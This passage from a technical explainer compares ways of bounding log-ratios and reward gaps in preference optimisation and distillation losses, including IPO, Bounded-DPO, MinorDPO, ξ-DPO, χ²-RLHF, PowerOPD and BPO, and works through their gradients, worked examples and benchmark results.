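Plain DPO is the most common example of training without a clip on the log-ratio. Huang and colleagues built χPO on the DPO trainer in TRL, a widely used open-source library for fine-tuning language models, and their settings list a clip range only for χPO. After one pass over the training data at β = 0.05, DPO scored as well as χPO, within the margin of error. The small Pythia model therefore trained well without a clip at ordinary settings, although DPO failed badly at β = 0.005.

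Some methods whose proofs assume a bounded log-ratio have worked without enforcing the bound. For example, XPO, the online method from Xie and colleagues, matched other online versions of DPO in a proof-of-concept experiment while using significantly less preference data. This suggests that an implementation need not enforce a bound assumed in the proof, though a small experiment can't show that log-ratios would stay within bounds in a longer run.

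RDPO, a method from Viano and colleagues, adds ratings to preference labels. They likewise left the bounded range in their theorem out of the method's standard loss. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the responses against GPT-4's on two benchmarks. RDPO ranked first among the methods tested in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark, and second or third in the rest.

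The penalty described earlier for leaving the range improved the results further for two of the three models, so restricting the range can help even when training is already stable. Unlike that penalty, a hard clip has zero gradient outside the range, so it may not bring the same benefit.

Developers can also reduce instability by changing the learning rate. Viano and colleagues lowered it from 10^(−6) to 10^(−7) for two of the baselines, which use a squared error instead of DPO's logistic loss. One of the two, IPO, also needed a larger β and log-ratios divided by response length. These changes affect every pair, whereas a clip affects only the extreme ones, but they require no threshold and leave no pair without a gradient.

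## What other ways are there to bound the range?

Several methods limit the log-ratio or the reward gap by changing the shape of the loss or score instead of cutting values off at a threshold. Most avoid the main drawback of a hard cap, which is that it gives no gradient outside its range. But they often add a parameter to tune or give up the link between the reward gap and the probability of a preference.

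### A finite target for the gap

IPO, the alternative to DPO from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, uses a squared error. Write h = ℓ_w − ℓ_l for the difference between the two log-ratios, so that Δ = βh. Up to a constant factor, the IPO loss for one pair is

( h − 1/(2β) )².

The loss is lowest at h = 1/(2β), which is 5 nats when β = 0.1. This corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5 for every β.

IPO derives its target from a different objective than DPO's. It maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed sampling distribution, minus the usual KL penalty. This win probability replaces the reward and always lies between 0 and 1, so the optimal policy's log-ratio lies between −1/β and 1/β. DPO's optimal policy has the same range only if we assume R_max is 1.

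The number 1/(2β) arises because IPO uses each label twice. The target for h is 1/β when the chosen response comes first and 0 when the order is reversed. The average of the two squared errors, ½(h − 1/β)² + ½h², equals (h − 1/(2β))² plus a constant.

Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and everyone prefers A. The optimal IPO policy gives A a probability of 99.3% when β = 0.1, 62% when β = 1 and 51% when β = 10. The optimal DPO policy gives A 100% at all three values. If only 80% of people prefer A, the IPO target at β = 0.1 falls from 5 nats to 3, while the DPO target is 13.9 nats. IPO is also easier to analyse because its optimal policy has an explicit formula, while DPO's generally does not, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) points out.

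The gradient of the IPO loss changes sign at the target, so training shrinks a gap that has grown too large, but the gradient also grows in proportion to the distance from the target. At β = 0.1, a pair misranked by 40 nats has a gradient nine times as large as a pair with a gap of zero, whereas under DPO it would be at most twice as large. A few mislabelled pairs can therefore do more damage under IPO, which may be why Viano and colleagues had to lower its learning rate.

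IPO's gap also can't be read directly as a preference probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.5 would mean 62% agreement, but in IPO it is the target when agreement is unanimous.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four responses. In one, response 4 beat each of the others 75% of the time. Response 1 won 99% of the time against response 2 but usually lost to responses 3 and 4. With weak regularisation, IPO favoured response 4 and DPO favoured response 1. The researchers attribute DPO's choice to the 99% preference, but this is doubtful. If every pair is equally common, an exact Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their total win rate, so DPO should also put response 4 first. Sampling or incomplete training may explain why it did not.

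Results on language models are less favourable to IPO. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for four training setups. IPO scored 4 to 11 percentage points below DPO in three of them and 2 points above it in the fourth, which used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

IPO does not prevent likelihood displacement either. Log-ratios of −20 and −25 meet a target gap of 5 nats as well as 2.5 and −2.5 do. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) shows training curves for a Mistral 7B model in which the rewards of chosen and rejected responses fall together under both IPO and DPO.

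### Limits on the rejected response

Displacement calls for a limit on one response, because a limit on the gap allows both to fall. Bounded-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture, λπ + (1 − λ)π_ref. In terms of log-ratios, the loss is

−log σ( β·ℓ_w − β·log( λ·e^(ℓ_l) + 1 − λ ) ).

The second logarithm cannot fall below log(1 − λ), or −0.69 when λ = 0.5. With β = 0.1, making the rejected response less probable can therefore add at most 0.069 to the gap. To lower the loss much further, training has to make the chosen response more probable.

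Bounded-DPO smoothly reduces the gradient on the rejected response as that response loses probability. It multiplies the gradient DPO would give at the same gap by λe^(ℓ_l)/(λe^(ℓ_l) + 1 − λ). With λ = 0.5, this factor is 0.99 at a log-ratio of 5, 0.5 at 0, 0.27 at −1 and 0.007 at −5.

Cho and colleagues prove that if training starts from the reference model and the loss never rises, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability. The gap between the chosen log-ratio and the rejected response's term starts at zero and cannot become negative unless the loss rises. The chosen log-ratio is therefore at least as large as the rejected response's term, which is at least log(1 − λ). With λ = 0.5, the chosen response can lose at most half its probability.

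The theorem covers a dataset with a single pair. With thousands of pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, so no such floor holds for each chosen response. The loss also does not keep the policy near the reference model, because minimizing it on a single pair gives the chosen response a probability of 1. However, in the 100-pass training run on a small Qwen model, Bounded-DPO raised the chosen response's probability and stayed much closer to the reference model than DPO did.

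MinorDPO has a sharper limit. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, count the rejected response only while the policy makes it more probable than the reference model does:

−log σ( β·ℓ_w − β·max(0, ℓ_l) ).

If ℓ_l is above zero, the gradient is the same as in DPO. If it is below zero, the loss becomes −log σ(β·ℓ_w), so the rejected response contributes no gradient.

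Every pair starts with ℓ_l = 0, at the kink. Training therefore mostly raises the probability of chosen responses, with less weight on those that have already risen. It lowers the probability of a rejected response only when other updates have raised it. This prevents excessive suppression but discards much of the information in the comparison. Xie, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may underfit some data and suggest a higher learning rate.

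Their justification also assumes that the optimal policy makes every chosen response more probable than before and every rejected one less probable. This can be false. A chosen response may only be the better of two bad ones, in which case the optimal policy would make both less probable.

The Bradley-Terry interpretation does not hold for MinorDPO or Bounded-DPO, because the probabilities of the two possible labels do not always sum to 100%. With β = 0.1 and both log-ratios at −10, MinorDPO gives each label a probability of 27%, for a total of 54%. For Bounded-DPO with λ = 0.5, the total is 57%. A proof that relies on maximum likelihood, like the one for χPO, therefore does not apply to these losses.

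Xie, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-7B-Chat on pairs of nearly identical mathematics solutions, on which DPO is prone to displacement. They tried values of β from 0.02 to 0.2 and two learning rates, and tested the models on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems. DPO did worst in every setting. At the higher learning rate and the two lowest values of β, its outputs degenerated into repeated tokens. MinorDPO did best in most settings and had the highest score at each learning rate. It also beat DPOP, a variant of DPO that penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability. This is good evidence that MinorDPO works with high learning rates and low values of β, although the training data suited it.

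Cho and colleagues compared the methods on more ordinary preference data using IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that software can check. The table gives each method's total score.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 23.03 | Not reported |
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 |
| MinorDPO | 26.05 | Not reported |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 |
| DPO plus a supervised loss | 25.95 | 73.53 |
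| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 27.15 | 74.28 |

Bounded-DPO scored highest with both models, beating DPO by 1.9 and 1.6 points. These differences could be chance, because Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once and the standard error with 541 prompts is nearly 2 points. On GSM8K, the small model solved 30.0% of problems after Bounded-DPO and 27.5% after DPO. Bounded-DPO also beat DPO at every λ tested, which makes a real but modest benefit more plausible.

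The supervised loss in the table is a common remedy for displacement, but it bounds neither the gap nor the log-ratio. With a weight of 1 and β = 0.1, it pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and does not weaken as the pair becomes well separated. In the 100-pass run, it drove the chosen responses' probability towards 100%. Huang and colleagues show that adding such a loss does not give DPO a single-policy guarantee unless the policy class is convex, and language models do not form a convex class.

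### Dividing the gap by its own scale

In ξ-DPO, a bounded range comes from normalisation. Write a_w and a_l for the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected responses. The method has no reference model, and its gap is

m = (a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|.

Both averages are zero or negative, so their difference can't be larger in magnitude than their sum, and m lies between −1 and 1. The loss is the square of ξ − m, with a leaky rectifier that shrinks the error to nearly zero once m exceeds the target ξ.

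A target of 0.35 means that the average negative log-probability of the rejected response should be about 2.1 times that of the chosen one. The normalised gap m can be the same for pairs with very different token probabilities. Average log-probabilities of −0.5 for the chosen response and −1.5 for the rejected one give m = 0.5, and so do −0.05 and −0.15. In the first case, a typical token has a probability of 61% in the chosen response and 22% in the rejected one, compared with 95% and 86% in the second.

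Bounding the gap does not bound its gradient. Fan and colleagues treat the denominator as a constant during each update, so the gradient is inversely proportional to |a_w + a_l|. For the same m, the second pair in the example has ten times the gradient of the first.

One method sets ξ at a percentile of the gaps that the starting model gives the training pairs. It uses the 95th percentile for data labelled by a strong reward model and the 99.9th for data from a weaker one. Over four datasets, this gave values from 0.28 to 0.9. Small changes in the percentile had little effect. For one Llama 3 model, the win rate was 56.4% at the 90th percentile and 57.5% at the 95th.

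ξ-DPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four setups, by 5 to 13 percentage points. It also beat SimPO, which has no reference model either, by 2 to 3 points. SimPO is the better comparison, because the large advantage over DPO may owe more to length normalisation and the missing reference model than to the bounded gap.

When Fan and colleagues removed the leaky rectifier, the loss pulled overlarge gaps back strongly, and the Llama model's win rate fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the 24.0% it had before preference training. Using an ordinary rectifier instead, which has zero gradient above the target, barely changed the win rate, at 57.2%.

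This result doesn't apply directly to IPO. Without a reference model, some pairs have gaps above the target before training, so a squared loss starts by weakening preferences that were already correct. IPO measures changes from the reference model, so every gap starts at zero and the loss mainly reduces gaps that training has pushed past the target.

The main drawback of ξ-DPO is that its loss does not measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It also needs a pass over the data to set ξ, and m does not correspond to a preference probability.

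### Which losses correct an extreme pair?

The losses behave very differently on the same extreme pairs. Take β = 0.1 and three cases.

- **Overlarge gap.** The chosen response has a log-ratio of 15 and the rejected one −25, so the gap is 4.
- **Badly misranked.** The two values are swapped, and the gap is −4.
- **Displaced.** The log-ratios are −25 and −50. The gap of 2.5 has the right sign, but the chosen response has become far less probable.

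Each cell gives the push on the log-probability of the chosen response, then the push on that of the rejected one. A positive number raises the probability. To make the rows comparable, every loss is scaled so that the chosen response of a new pair gets a push of 0.5. The ξ-DPO row also requires actual probabilities, so it assumes 200-token responses with an average log-probability of −0.5 under the starting model.

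| Loss | Overlarge gap | Badly misranked | Displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.02, −0.02 | 0.98, −0.98 | 0.08, −0.08 |
| DPO, gap capped at −2 and 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| IPO | −3.5, 3.5 | 4.5, −4.5 | −2.0, 2.0 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.17, 0 | 0.98, −0.98 | 0.92, 0 |
| MinorDPO | 0.18, 0 | 0.98, −0.98 | 0.92, 0 |
| ξ-DPO, ξ = 0.35 | 0.22, −0.22 | 0.74, −0.74 | 0.27, −0.27 |

Only IPO shrinks the oversized gap. Bounded-DPO and MinorDPO widen it about five times as fast as DPO, because they barely count the fall in the rejected response's probability and keep raising that of the chosen response. ξ-DPO also widens it, because a difference of 40 nats over 200 tokens gives a normalised gap of only 0.19, well below the target.

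Unlike the two-sided cap, all the alternatives correct the misranked pair. IPO corrects it most strongly, which helps if the label is right but is risky if it is wrong.

For the displaced pair, IPO lowers the chosen response's probability even further, because the gap is above IPO's target. Bounded-DPO and MinorDPO handle this pair best, because they strongly push up the chosen response's probability and apply no push to the rejected response. No loss in the table corrects both an overlarge gap and a displaced pair, so the choice depends on which failure a developer expects.

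### A smooth limit on the χ² penalty

Methods with a separate reward model can limit the penalty instead of the gap. In χ²-RLHF, the variant of χPO mentioned earlier, Huang and colleagues replace the probability ratio π/π_ref with a smoothed version, π/(π_ref + ηπ), which never exceeds 1/η. A response with a log-ratio of 10 would count as about 22,000 in an average of plain ratios, but as less than 100 in an average of smoothed ratios with η = 0.01. This makes an average over a limited sample much less noisy.

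The effect on training depends on how fast the total penalty rises as a response gains probability. When the penalty is averaged over the policy's own responses, this rate is β/η · (1 − 1/(1 + ηz)²), where z is the ratio. With η = 0.1, the rate is 1.7β at a ratio of 1, 7.5β at 10 and 9.9β at 100. Without smoothing, it would be 2β, 20β and 200β. The smoothed rate levels off but never falls as the ratio grows, so the penalty keeps pushing down the probability of an extreme response.

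Whether that push is strong enough depends on η. The total penalty cannot exceed β/η, so, as with a capped KL penalty, a larger gain in reward outweighs it. With β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, η = 0.1 allows a penalty of up to 1, which is enough to cancel any reward, while η = 0.5 limits it to 0.2. A developer would want η to be at most β/R_max, which requires some knowledge of R_max.

Like the older pipeline, this variant also needs a reward model and fresh samples from the policy. Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO in their summarisation experiment but did not test this variant, so its practical value is unknown.

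### A bounded score in distillation

The most direct comparison with clipping comes from distillation, which uses a teacher model in the ratio instead of a reference model. In on-policy distillation, a small student model generates responses and learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each token. The usual reward for a token is log(π_T/π), where π_T is the teacher's probability and π the student's. *PowerOPD* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found rewards as low as about −50 before training. The lowest were near the beginning of responses, where a change affects all the text that follows.

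Their alternative replaces each logarithm with a power:

r = π_T^α − π^α, with α > 0.

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so this reward lies between −1 and 1. It is positive whenever the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. As α approaches zero, r/α approaches the log-ratio.

The researchers also tried three ways of controlling the ordinary log-ratio. The first clipped it to between −1 and 1, the threshold that worked best in their search. The second compressed it smoothly with tanh, and the third standardised it within each batch. They trained student models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters with teachers of 4 and 8 billion, all from the Qwen3 family. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem and three training runs.

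| Teacher and student | Log-ratio | Clipped | Tanh | Standardised | Power, best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B to 0.6B | 19.13% | 22.49% | 21.06% | 18.25% | 25.50% |
| 8B to 0.6B | 21.18% | 24.12% | 23.79% | 22.87% | 25.05% |
| 4B to 1.7B | 30.98% | 32.06% | 33.94% | 16.95% | 36.02% |
| 8B to 1.7B | 31.85% | 32.68% | 32.47% | 33.00% | 34.45% |

Clipping improved accuracy in all four settings, by 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points, so Zhao and colleagues are too harsh in describing it as a failure. The power reward did better, but the table shows its result at the best α for each setting, which favours it. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher and the smaller student, the power reward scored below clipping at four of the eight values of α.

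The clipped reward has the same range as the power reward and also keeps the correct sign, so boundedness can't explain the difference between them, although the paper concludes that the unbounded logarithm causes the instability. A better explanation is how each reward treats rare tokens. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 1% and the student gives it 3%. The log-ratio is −1.1, which clipping turns into the maximum penalty of −1. With α = 1, the power reward is only −0.02. If the probabilities are 30% and 90%, the clipped reward is again −1, but the power reward is −0.6. The power reward therefore concentrates training on tokens to which at least one model gives a high probability.

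The gradient measurements fit this account. For one pair of models, the gradient norm spiked near 1,000 with the plain log-ratio and often exceeded 10 with clipping or tanh. With the power reward, it stayed between 0.25 and 0.35. Some of this difference comes from the smaller scale of the rewards, which an optimiser such as Adam largely compensates for.

Training with the power reward no longer minimizes the KL divergence. For a single token choice and α = 1, its average gradient instead reduces the squared distance between the student's and teacher's probabilities. Matching the teacher exactly is still a solution, but differences on rare tokens contribute little, which could matter in tasks where rare tokens are important. Zhao and colleagues tested the power reward only on mathematics.

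The method also cannot replace the log-ratio of a whole response. If each token in a 200-token response has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about e^(−139). Raising that to any positive power of ordinary size still gives a number close to zero, so the reward would be close to zero for almost every response.

### Limits derived from the optimisation problem

A developer usually picks a clipping threshold by experiment. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning*, instead make the limit part of the problem and solve for the best policy. The ratio here is ρ = π/π_old, as in PPO. They maximise the expected improvement over the old policy, subject to

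1 − ε ≤ ρ ≤ 1 + ε

for every possible response. The objective is linear in the probabilities, so the solution goes to the edges of the permitted range. In the simplest case, every response with an above-median value gets a ratio of 1 + ε and every one below the median gets 1 − ε. The median appears because the gains and losses in probability must cancel.

If four responses with rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 are equally likely under the old policy, and ε = 0.2, the best permitted policy gives the first two a probability of 20% each and the last two 30% each. Ao and colleagues prove that such a policy is never worse than the old one.

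An exact split at the median isn't always possible. If a policy gives 25% probability to the worse of two responses and 75% to the better one, the simple formula produces probabilities that don't sum to one. Adding a small smoothing term solves this by letting the target ratio vary continuously between the two limits.

A neural network may not be able to represent the ideal policy, so the practical method, BPO, trains towards it with the loss

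|A| · |ρ − ρ*|,

where A is the advantage and ρ* the ideal ratio. PPO's loss has the same slope until the ratio reaches its target and is flat beyond it. BPO's slope reverses there. With ε = 0.2, a good response whose ratio has reached 1.5 has no gradient in PPO, while BPO pulls it back towards 1.2. This is IPO's idea applied to the step since the last batch.

PPO already has unbounded gradients for bad responses that have become more probable, and BPO's correction has the drawback of also making them unbounded for good ones. The gradient with respect to a response's log-probability is proportional to ρ, so a good response's gradient is 40 times as large at a ratio of 40 as at a ratio of 1. The full method also trains an extra network to estimate the median. In a test on a simulated humanoid robot, using the mean instead worked about as well, so developers can probably omit this network.

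BPO matched or beat PPO in most of the simulated robotics tasks and video games that Ao and colleagues tried. Their evidence on language models is much more limited, because they fine-tuned only one 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of competition problems. They used a version of BPO that, like GRPO, compares responses within a group. This version kept its gains with wider limits and more updates per batch, whereas GRPO became unstable.

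The derivation justifies the form of the limit but not its value, since ε still has to be tuned. Like PPO's clip, the limit applies only to the change since the last batch.
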